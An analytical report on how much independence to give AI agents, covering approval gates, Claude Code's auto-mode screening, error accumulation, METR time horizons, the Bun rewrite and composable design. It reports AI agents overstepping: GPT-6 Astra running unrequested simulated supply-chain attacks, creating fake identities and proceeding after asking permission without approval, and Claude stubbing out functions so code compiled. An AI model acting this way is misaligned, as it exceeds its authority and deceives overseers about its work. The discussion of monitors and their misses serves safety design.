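For a study that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

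The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than programmers at their own jobs. The decline over a session is consistent with habit, but it may also arise because people who approve quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it used the study to justify removing most of these requests. Even so, a reviewer who misses more than four in five clearly dangerous commands is much weaker than assumed in the argument for approval. If the shop's staff did no better with wrong refunds, checking 30-dollar refunds would pay for itself only if at least about one in six were wrong.

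Many users also bypass approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. Requiring approval too often may therefore provide no protection, because users bypass the requests.

### Fewer, better-placed gates

Designers can respond by asking for approval less often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring approval of every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer.

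The best support for asking for approval less often comes from Claude Code, where users reject only 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action but 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People evidently do scrutinise some requests. However, a user may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or not to their taste, so the 39 per cent doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. Anthropic also has not reported an experiment that changes only the number of requests and measures how many bad actions get through.

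How an approval step works may matter as much as where it is placed. IMDA suggests letting reviewers edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, and requiring a written justification for high-risk decisions. It also advises that the system refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available. These precautions are sensible, but IMDA supports them with company examples rather than measured results. For instance, the recruitment company X0PA keeps human decisions at shortlisting and final selection, and trains recruiters to expect that its agents may misread unusual careers.

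Moving approval gates also leaves the remaining actions without human review. The shop can accept this if its software already enforces a maximum refund, a daily total and an ownership check. A company with a legal duty of human oversight may have less choice.

### Automatic screening of routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic check. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. The check works in stages:

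1. Reading files and searching go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project, which the user can review and undo later.
2. A fast model examines any other action and answers only yes or no to blocking it. It errs towards blocking.
3. If the fast model objects, the same check runs again with step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms.
4. A blocked agent can try another way, but after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

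The last stage is a version of OpenAI's failure trigger. The checking model is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves. Human reviewers usually do read the explanations and may be persuaded by them.

In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise overwriting its history.

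In the later study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers rejected six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6 per cent. Human review could still be useful as a second layer, because the testers were sifting through many routine requests. They might have done better with only a handful of doubtful cases, which is how a company would normally combine the two.

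Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode, as graded by a model. Users chose their own mode, and those who work on more sensitive systems may prefer manual approval, which would make it look worse than it is.

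Together, these results are fairly good evidence that automatic screening is better than a distracted person at spotting dangerous commands. They provide less evidence about how it compares with a careful person. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

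Screening refunds may also be harder than screening actions that look dangerous in themselves, such as deleting a database. To catch a refund for the wrong kettle, the shop would have to give the checking model the order history as well as the conversation and the proposed payment.

### Checking the reviewers

IMDA advises companies to track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean reviewers are approving everything, and short response times may mean fatigue or automation bias. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

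IMDA cites no study showing that these indicators detect poor review, and both are ambiguous. A low override rate may also mean that the agent makes few errors. If the shop reviews 50 refunds a day and 2 per cent are wrong, a perfect reviewer rejects about one a day, and a reviewer who misses half the errors rejects about one every two days. The shop would need weeks of records to tell the two reviewers apart, and would first have to know the true error rate.

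Response times can also be a misleading measure of attention. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer than others to go from first human review to completion, during a period when human review was declining. Much of that time may have been spent waiting. To measure attention, a company would have to record how long the reviewer had the case open and whether they looked at the order history.

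The study with paid testers suggests a more direct method. The shop could add refunds it knows are wrong to the review queue, with the payment disabled, and count how many its staff reject. That would measure the catch rate *c* in the cost calculation, which neither of IMDA's indicators does. The planted cases would have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who rejects a 10,000-dollar refund may still approve one for a kettle whose replacement has already shipped.

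## The argument for limiting independence, and the objections

Checks and approvals take time and money, and they sometimes stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. The argument that companies should accept this cost has four premises:

1. Errors accumulate over a long run.
2. Some errors are costly and irreversible.
3. Limits prevent more harm than they cost in usefulness.
4. Better models will not soon make limits needless.

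A company that rejected any one of them would have a reason to give its agents more independence. If every mistake were easy to reverse, for example, the shop could let its refund agent choose the amount of each refund, then correct the accounts at the end of the week.

### Errors over a long run

An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten steps right in a row (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For twenty steps, the chance falls to 36 per cent. Gradient Flow's *Nine Practical Rules for Agents Doing Real Work*, a newsletter article on how companies build agents, uses the ten-step figure to help explain why a short demonstration can look extraordinary while a longer business process fails.

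The calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk of error, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents do repair some mistakes, as when a coding agent introduces a bug, sees a test fail and fixes the bug later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation non-profit METR, attributes models' progress on longer tasks mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

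Suppose that *e* is the chance of an error at each step, and *d* is the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs in time. The chance that *n* steps end well is then

(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

Errors may also cluster in difficult cases. Suppose the agent never errs in half of its cases and errs on 10 per cent of steps in the other half. It still gets 95 per cent of steps right on average, but more of its runs are free of errors than if it erred on 5 per cent of steps in every case.

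| Average error rate of 5% per step | Ten steps succeed | Twenty steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no repair | 60% | 36% |
| Agent repairs half of its errors | 78% | 60% |
| Agent repairs four-fifths of its errors | 90% | 82% |
| No repair, but all errors fall in the harder half of cases | 67% | 56% |

Successes and failures do cluster by task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed in all six on another third. If each run had been an independent coin toss, fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks would have shown six successes.

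The objection therefore shows that the simple calculation is wrong, but not that long runs are safe. Retrying is useless if an agent always fails at a certain kind of task, and the company has to find out which tasks those are. The agent also needs some sign that it has made an error before it can repair it. To finish twenty steps correctly 90 per cent of the time, an agent with a 5 per cent error rate per step must repair about nine in ten of its errors. A coding agent with good tests might manage that, but the refund agent gets no sign of an error when it pays for the wrong kettle.

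This premise supports adding checks along the way more than it supports keeping runs short. If errors are independent and nothing is checked until the end, an agent that starts again after each failed run needs about 56 steps on average to complete a twenty-step task correctly. With a reliable check every five steps, an agent that repeats only the failed block needs about 26. Gradient Flow recommends this kind of design, with checkpoints, reversible actions and the ability to resume from a known good state, and advises teams to measure recovery separately from first-attempt accuracy. The saving disappears if the check is unreliable or the agent can't undo the failed block.

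### What time horizons show

METR has the best-known measurements of how success changes with the length of a task. It times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, then runs agents on the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it expects success four times in five. Neither figure measures how long an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do.

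Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes when METR tested it in late 2025, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. These two numbers allow a rough test of the claim that errors accumulate. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, a success rate of 80 per cent at 27 minutes would imply

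0.8^(289/27) ≈ 0.09

or 9 per cent at 289 minutes. METR's estimate was 50 per cent, so the model did much better on long tasks than a constant error rate predicts.

The same numbers also show why a long horizon gives a company little assurance of reliability. The model failed one in five tasks at a length of 27 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50 per cent success does not address reliability at all, and notes the lack of data at 95 or 99 per cent. METR replies that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to grow at a similar pace.

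Both horizons have since lengthened. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50 per cent horizon that Marcus puts at sixteen hours. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80 per cent horizon as four hours. If the error rate were constant, the four-hour figure would imply 41 per cent success at sixteen hours, not far below the measured 50 per cent. However, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours. The estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates, and METR's figure for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent when it changed its task suite in January 2026 (METR, 2026).

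METR then added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

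Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did this less well than people. Training by trial and error works best where software can check the answer, which may explain part of the gap.

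Like the judgement tasks, ordinary work seldom comes with a full specification and an automatic check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

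Naam uses these figures, with similar ones from Google, to estimate an 80 per cent horizon in real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These horizons are shorter than METR's partly because METR times people who are new to each task and work more slowly than a company's own experts. Naam allows that this could account for as much as a tenfold difference, but finds that the gap is larger than that.

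A refund case takes a member of staff perhaps six minutes, so it falls within all of these horizons. But no shop would accept a wrong decision in one case out of five. Agents can also be inconsistent. ShellBench, a benchmark built partly from millions of anonymised interactions with agents, tests them on everyday jobs involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts, and runs each job three times. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the jobs, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which cites TechCrunch. Testing each type of refund once would therefore not show whether an agent handles it reliably.

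### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Three cases of agents doing real work show how much the damage can vary. According to its user, the assistant that cancelled a stranger's place in a gym class could not restore it. The agent in Anthropic's log guessed which computing job its user wanted to cancel and tried to delete the one with the most similar name. In the third case, the programmer Jarred Sumner set many copies of Claude to work on one codebase.

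*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) recounts that about two minutes into the run, one copy used a command in Git, which tracks versions of code, to set its unfinished changes aside. Another copy brought set-aside changes back. Then came a command that resets the folder and discards all unrecorded changes. Because the copies shared the folder, each could destroy the others' work while tidying its own. Sumner told Claude to rewrite the instructions to ban such commands, and the run resumed. Only about two minutes' work was at risk, but the same command on the tenth day could have destroyed far more.

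No attacker was involved in any of these cases, so a filter for hostile messages would have made no difference. Each agent was trying to do what its user had asked, and each had working access to the thing it damaged or tried to delete.

The 2026 incidents in which models under test reached real outside systems are weaker evidence about deployed agents, because in one evaluation the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had enabled live internet access and disabled a safeguard, according to OpenAI. AISI also stressed that the configurations were not commercially available, SecurityBrief UK reports.

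A sceptic can accept all of this and still doubt that it justifies special limits. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of its customers' tool calls are irreversible, which suggests that most errors can be repaired. Employees also send emails to the wrong person and delete the wrong files. Businesses tolerate some such mistakes, pay compensation and carry on, and the sceptic sees no reason to hold software to a stricter standard.

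Small losses probably do not justify limiting an agent's independence. If a refund agent saves a shop six minutes of staff time per case, at 20 dollars an hour, it saves two dollars per case. On 500 cases a day that comes to 1,000 dollars, which easily covers ten mistaken refunds of 30 dollars each.

The comparison changes when the possible loss is large. Suppose the agent could also delete the order database, which would cost the shop 50,000 dollars. One deletion in every 25,000 cases would then cancel the entire saving. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower, the shop would need about 75,000 cases without a deletion, by the calculation used for the 25 trials of the Bounded Autonomy Layer. At 500 cases a day, that would take five months, and the shop would be exposed to the risk throughout. The shop could instead remove the agent's ability to delete in an afternoon, without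 needing this evidence.

An agent handles every case with the same model and instructions, so if it misreads a policy, the mistake can affect every similar customer until someone spots it. Ten employees who misread a policy will usually do so in different ways, and colleagues may notice. In one ShellBench task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3 per cent of cases.

ShellBench also shows that checking only an agent's result can miss a serious fault. Agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7 per cent of all attempts, and in about 10 per cent of those with a broadly correct result. In a task involving laptop handover records, agents failed to recognise and hide a confidential access token in 18.6 per cent of attempts. A manager who checked only whether the records were complete would have approved some of those. The benchmark did not test the companies'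 own consumer products, so its rates don't apply directly to what customers use, but they make it hard to argue that only badly built agents have this problem.

### What limits cost in usefulness

Critics of strict limits can argue that companies underestimate how much useful work they lose, because harm from an agent appears in logs, complaints and bank statements, but the work a limit prevents does not. If a company doesn't let an agent work on a large software migration, for example, nobody records the year of engineering that the agent might have saved. Critics can also argue that the loss is greatest for the most valuable tasks, which tend to be long, open-ended and full of actions that change something. Every approval that staff must give also slows the work that agents are still allowed to do.

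OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. The trade was hypothetical, and employees of a company that sells coding agents may be unusually keen on them. But even if the agents are worth much less than these answers suggest, a rule that kept such a team from using them would have to prevent a great deal of harm to be justified.

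Stricter limits can also prevent an agent from doing its job. When Sankar and colleagues withheld every tool that could change a record, most attacks failed, but so did most legitimate tasks.

One reply is that limits need not fall equally on all tasks. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe a system for managing chains of shops that adjusts the amount of checking to the risk of each task:

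- **Light.** One model plans the work, and a software gateway checks each tool call for permission and scope before running it. This is for questions and other read-only work, and covers 55 per cent of tasks.
- **Standard.** A second model, with different instructions, reviews the plan before the gateway runs anything.
- **Full.** A further model checks the outcome, and another proposes repairs if something went wrong. About 15 per cent of tasks need this.

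The system scores the risk of a task from 0 to 1:

*R* = 0.35 × severity + 0.25 × number of records + 0.25 × crossing of boundaries + 0.15 × past failure rate

A single refund has a severity of 0.3, affects one record and stays within one shop. If 2 per cent of similar tasks have failed, it scores about 0.11. That is below the 0.25 threshold for the light tier, but the refund goes to standard review because it changes a record. A task can move up a tier while it runs, for instance if the agent tries to use a tool that changes something. The agent doing the work can't move it back down.

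Pan and Hou report 46.8 per cent less delay and 58.2 per cent lower model costs than with full checking of every task, at the same level of safety. The system completed 88.9 per cent of tasks and recovered automatically from 67 per cent of initial failures. These figures support setting limits in proportion to risk, which answers much of the complaint about delay. They don't show that the limits are worth having, because the comparison doesn't include a system with fewer controls.

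Pan and Hou also evaluated their own product. Their selection rule appears to contain a mistake. As printed, it sends every task that changes a record to the standard review tier, whatever its score. A mass deletion across several brands would score about 0.85, above the 0.60 threshold for the full tier, but would still start in the standard tier. Elsewhere they assign such tasks to the full tier, so the software may differ from the formula, or these tasks may reach the full tier only through the rule for moving tasks up.

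Nobody has shown that limits in general prevent more harm than they cost. The 25-task experiment with the Bounded Autonomy Layer was too small to settle the matter, and most of the surveyed companies that keep their agents on short runs have not measured what longer ones would achieve. The premise is easier to defend one limit at a time. A limit is worth having when

*h* × *L* > *b* × *v* + *k*

where *h* is the number of harmful actions it stops, *L* is the average loss from each, *b* is the number of useful actions it blocks, *v* is the average value of those, and *k* is the cost of running it.

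A read-only rule clearly fails the test for the shop, because it would give up savings of 1,000 dollars a day to avoid about 300 dollars in mistaken refunds. A check that the order belongs to the customer blocks almost no legitimate refunds and costs almost nothing to run, so it passes even if it stops only one wrong payment a week. Debating whether to "limit agents" in general would obscure this difference between the two rules.

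### Will better models make limits needless?

Some builders, including the Anthropic engineer who simplified a harness when a new Claude model came out, expect much of today's structure to become a burden. On this view, a team that builds a fixed sequence of stages for a weak model will still be forcing a stronger model through those stages a year later. Sumner similarly ends his account of the Bun project by saying that "one engineer can do a lot more today than a year ago."

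ShellBench offers some support. One version of Meta's Muse model scored 56 per cent in a harness called Pi but 38.1 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Code, which evidently suited it less. Gradient Flow reports a gap of the same size between the best and worst harness settings for an open model. However, ShellBench also found that the choice of harness mattered more for stronger models than for weaker ones, the opposite of what one would expect if strong models were outgrowing structure. Marcus goes further and attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, although he presents this only as likely and does not measure it.

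Models are improving fast enough to make the question urgent for some limits. If the 80 per cent horizon on METR's tasks was four hours in early 2026 and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a 40-hour week about a year later. A team that splits work into short stages because its model loses track of long ones should then expect to remove the stages soon. The wait may be longer, since Naam finds that the horizon in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than such projections imply.

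### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and its command-line tool has over 22 million downloads a month. It consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, caused many of Bun's crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, prevents many such errors automatically. Sumner, who created Bun, estimated that three engineers would need about a year to rewrite it in Rust by hand, and says the team would never have done it.

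He and Claude did it in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was testing an unreleased model, Claude Fable 5, for his own employer. At the busiest times 64 copies worked at once. The work went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate patterns from Zig into Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide. Other copies worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
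2. Claude translated three files as a trial. For each file, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections.
3. The same procedure ran on all 1,448 files. None of the result worked at first.
4. Claude used about 16,000 error messages from the Rust compiler as a list of things to fix.
5. It repaired the code until every test passed on every supported system.

According to Bun, the suite contained more than 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks on one version of Linux alone. Nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were running. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

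The new version still introduced 19 known bugs that the old one did not have. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated a list sat inside a check that Rust runs in development builds but leaves out of releases, so released builds silently skipped the update. The team has fixed all 19. Willison (2026) found evidence in his own copy of Claude Code that Anthropic was already shipping the Rust version to customers.

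This is strong evidence that an agent can do valuable work far beyond ten steps, but other tasks of similar size may not go as well, because this one had several unusual advantages. The old program was an exact specification of the new one. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version without changes. The compiler found thousands of errors at no cost. All the work happened in a separate copy of the code, and even merging it into the main version did not release it to ordinary users. If the attempt had failed, Bun would have lost some money and a week or two of Sumner's time.

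The project was also highly structured. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, kept the reviewing copies separate from the writing ones, and spent most of the 11 days reading their output. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also stresses that the job took more than typing a prompt. When Sumner asked Claude to make all the components compile, it began replacing the difficult functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing useful, until a new rule for the reviewers stopped this. Some tests could use up the machine's network connections or start about 10,000 processes. These needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so he had the operating system cap their memory and processor use, but the machine still crashed several times.

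Claude wrote and revised the workflows at Sumner's request, often during the run. He could replace a bad procedure within hours, which fits the view that fixed structure goes out of date. The example fits less well with the idea that strong models need no structure. The shop couldn't copy the method for refunds, because it has no set of 60,000 tests to check whether each customer got the right amount.

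### When abler models overstep

A more capable model may be better at staying within its limits or better at getting around them. Results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, provide evidence for both.

In September 2026, AISI published simulations in which the models could attack the supply chain, meaning software that other programs depend on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the assignment. Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber activity switched off. The rates therefore show what the model may do without one of its main safeguards, but provide little evidence of how often a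 customer's agent would attempt such an attack.

The comparison also does not separate willingness to attack from ability to succeed. If both models had started the same number of attacks and Sol had failed at more of them, Astra's rate of completed attacks would still be higher. The distinction matters less when deciding what an agent can access, because a completed attack does damage whether willingness or ability explains the higher rate.

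*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software-security company Socket, draws on the independent tests in OpenAI's documentation for the model. Astra created fake identities in some of the simulations. It also sometimes asked for permission and then continued without approval, so an instruction to ask first is evidently not equivalent to an approval gate.

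When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal use, the newer model, Astra, received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also says Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Similarly, in Kanchi's experiments, the newest Claude models left a rival agent alone in situations where an older Claude model always interfered. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

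These findings are compatible, because Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary coding and worse in a security exercise that rewards breaking into things. A company has to consider both how often an agent oversteps and how much damage it can do each time. If a new model oversteps half as often but causes three times the damage each time, the expected harm rises by half.

Better models may soon make some limits unnecessary, particularly those that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as short stages and repeated reminders. A company should expect to remove these as tests allow. The case for keeping limits on what the agent can reach is much stronger, because no measurement so far shows a model that never oversteps.

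### Conditions for widening the limits

Both sides would give an agent more freedom in some circumstances. Gradient Flow, which favours firm limits, accepts greater autonomy where a task calls for exploration or open-ended planning. Sumner gave his agents a great deal of freedom, but only after a trial on three files and with a large set of tests in place. These circumstances share three features, which a company can often create where they are missing.

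Before an agent gets more freedom, someone, or preferably some software, must be able to tell a good result from a bad one without redoing the work. The shop can't fully check every refund decision this way, but code can compare the amount with the price paid and look for a replacement on the same order. These checks make a bad investigation less likely to end in a bad payment, so the agent can have more freedom in how it investigates. The agent's judgement of whether an unhappy customer deserves a goodwill gesture is harder to check, and METR's results on judgement tasks are a reason to widen that discretion last.

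**Reversible actions.** Many actions are irreversible only because nobody has built in a delay. If the shop holds each refund for a day, it can cancel a wrong one before the money is sent, and the only drawback is that customers wait longer. Pan and Hou's gateway offers dry runs, which show what a tool would do before it runs. Bun's gap between merging and releasing served a similar purpose. When an action can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer, the check has to happen beforehand.

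The company needs to know how often the agent has been wrong at this kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates for its research agents ranging from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, so an average across all tasks would mislead anyone deciding about either task.

Suppose the shop wants to raise its agent's limit from 100 to 200 dollars. A good record on smaller refunds is weak evidence that the agent will handle larger ones well, because larger claims may involve more fraud and more complicated orders. The shop could let the agent propose decisions on refunds between 100 and 200 dollars while staff continue to decide them without seeing its proposals. If the agent and staff agree in 149 cases in a row, and the staff are right, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that the agent's error rate is below 2 per cent. It would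 need 299 such cases in a row to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

The two sides differ over what should happen after that. Gradient Flow advises teams to observe which paths repeat reliably and turn them into ordinary code, so that an agent faces fewer open choices as it matures. Those who expect structure to become obsolete would let a proven agent take on more. Code is cheaper and easier to test for refunds of lost parcels, which all look alike. A wider limit makes more sense for disputes that differ every time, because they have no stable path to turn into code.

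Any such record applies to only one combination of model and harness. According to Gradient Flow, changing either creates a new system that needs a new evaluation. If the shop has kept the 149 cases, with the order histories as they stood at the time, it can test a new model on them with the payment tool disabled before the model handles any customers.

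## Composability

Composability is the ability to combine, test and replace the parts of a system separately. It lets a shop change the model in its refund system without retesting the whole system. Composability depends on each part's interface, an agreed description of what the part accepts and returns.

Modularity is a weaker property than composability, because the separate parts of a modular system may still depend on each other's inner workings. A shop could keep its order lookup and its payment code in different files, for example, and still find that the payment code works only after the lookup has run. Interoperability means that parts from different makers can exchange messages. A courier's agent may correctly interpret every message from the shop's agent, though neither company can predict what will happen when the other changes its model.

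A system with a single agent can be composable if, for example, that agent has six well-specified tools. Using several agents does not guarantee composability, because five agents that all write to one shared conversation may be impossible to test separately.

### Five ways to arrange model calls

The "simple, composable patterns" that Anthropic recommends are five arrangements of model calls. They differ in how much the programmer settles beforehand.

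| Pattern | What the programmer fixes | What the models decide | Where a check fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | The steps and their order | The content of each step | Between any two steps |
| Routing | The categories, and what happens in each | Which category a case belongs to | After the sorting, before any tool runs |
| Parallel calls | The subtasks or number of attempts, and how code combines the results | Each result | Where the code combines them |
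| Orchestrator and workers | The available tools and the workers' permissions | What the subtasks are and how many there are | On the list of subtasks, and on each worker's result |
| Evaluator and optimiser | The criteria and the maximum number of rounds | The draft, the criticism and the revision | After each round, and on the final draft |

Anthropic describes checks in code, which it calls gates, only for chaining. The other checks in the table come right after a model makes a choice that later steps depend on.

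The shop's refund workflow is mostly a chain of model calls, with code that checks the customer's order between calls. Splitting the work gives each call an easier task, and the shop accepts some delay in return. The code can reject an order number that doesn't exist, but it can't detect when a real number belongs to the wrong kettle.

Routing lets the shop use different prompts and tools for refunds, technical support and general questions, so that improving one prompt does not make the others worse. It can also send easy questions to a cheaper model. However, a request that is misclassified at the start can miss the checks it needs. If the model classifies "Where is my other kettle?" as a delivery question, the refund checks never run.

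Parallel calls come in two forms. In sectioning, each call does a different job. One model might answer the customer while another screens her message for inappropriate requests. Anthropic says this tends to work better than asking one call to do both. In voting, several calls do the same job. If three calls each have an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging a photograph of a cracked kettle, the majority will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. But three calls to the same model probably share many of their mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

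The orchestrator pattern does not fit neatly within Anthropic's definition of a workflow, because a model chooses the subtasks. For a complaint about seven items, the orchestrator might create one worker for each item, or a single worker for the courier's damage report. This flexibility suits coding, where nobody knows in advance how many files need changes, but it also means code has to limit how many workers the orchestrator creates and what each can do.

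In the evaluator-optimiser pattern, one model call writes a draft, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. Anthropic recommends the pattern where the criteria are clear and feedback demonstrably improves the work, and gives literary translation as an example. The shop could use it to write a delicate apology. Ordinary code would be better for checking the amount of a refund, because it can compare the amount with the price paid.

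### Shared protocols

Two protocols have made it easier to connect parts from different makers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, standardises how an application offers tools, documents and data to a language model. An agent can list the available tools, read their descriptions and call them in a standard format. The shop can write its order lookup once and use it with any harness that supports MCP. Agent2Agent (A2A) covers messages between agents from different companies or frameworks. The shop's agent could use it to send a courier's agent a request to trace a parcel, whichever model the courier uses.

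Neither protocol determines what each agent is allowed to do. deVadoss (2026), in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents*, calls them useful carriers that do not by themselves solve authorisation, data classification or accountability. Suppose the courier's agent reports that a kettle broke in transit and asks the shop's agent to refund the customer. Even if the message is valid A2A and comes from a recognised sender, the courier's authority to commit the shop's money depends on the contract between the two companies and on whether someone has turned that contract into a permission rule.

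Even with a common format, an agent must also work out which tool or partner it needs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures between agents that serve different parties and hold their own private information. These include "wording-driven discovery", where an agent may get a job simply because its description is better written, and capabilities that no other agent discovers. Neither has a counterpart in the best-known list of failures for agents that share a workspace.

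Mannix's *Designing Governable Agents*, an article from Walmart's technology division, raises a different objection, that teams building directly on MCP tie themselves to its current assumptions about context and control, which may change. He proposes a layer above MCP that declares each agent's capabilities, inputs and outputs, data restrictions, approval rules and authority. This declaration resembles an action contract but covers a whole agent. A company could then replace MCP without redefining what its agents are allowed to do. The article reports no results. The extra layer makes more sense at a company where thousands of developers can build agents than at one with a single developer.

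### Testing, replacing and restricting parts

The case for composability is that engineers can test and replace each part separately, and give it only the permissions it needs.

Ordinary code is easy to test. An engineer can run a set of refund rules on 1,000 invented orders and check each result. A part that contains a model is harder to test, because its interface usually specifies the form of the output but little of its content.

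Sometimes even the format of a model's output is wrong. *MASLab* (2025), which brought many multi-agent methods into one codebase, examined AgentVerse, a method that requires a model to name a set number of agents in a fixed format. With a fairly small model, formatting errors made up 53 per cent of the failures on one benchmark and 57 per cent on another. The researchers picked this case because it was an outlier, and newer models are probably better at following formats. Formatting errors are also easy for software to detect. But if the extraction step wrongly passes on the number of the replacement order, every format check still succeeds.

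A good interface can eliminate some errors. While Anthropic was building a coding agent, its model made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the model then used it without error. They spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The shop's refund tool could similarly require an item's unique identifier instead of a description such as "the kettle".

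Testing each part separately still leaves gaps. The step that writes replies may do well on tidy test inputs but badly on the previous step's actual output. deVadoss warns that a company with many small agents can end up with a small test for each and no test of what they do together.

Companies have good reason to want replaceable models, because better ones come out every few months. Pan and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the 22 deployed systems for which they had an answer used more than one model. Half of the 20 interviewed teams did so, mostly to save money or to handle speech or chemistry. But some teams kept an old model running beside a new one because upgrading had broken working agents, whose prompts, harnesses and tests depended on the old model's behaviour.

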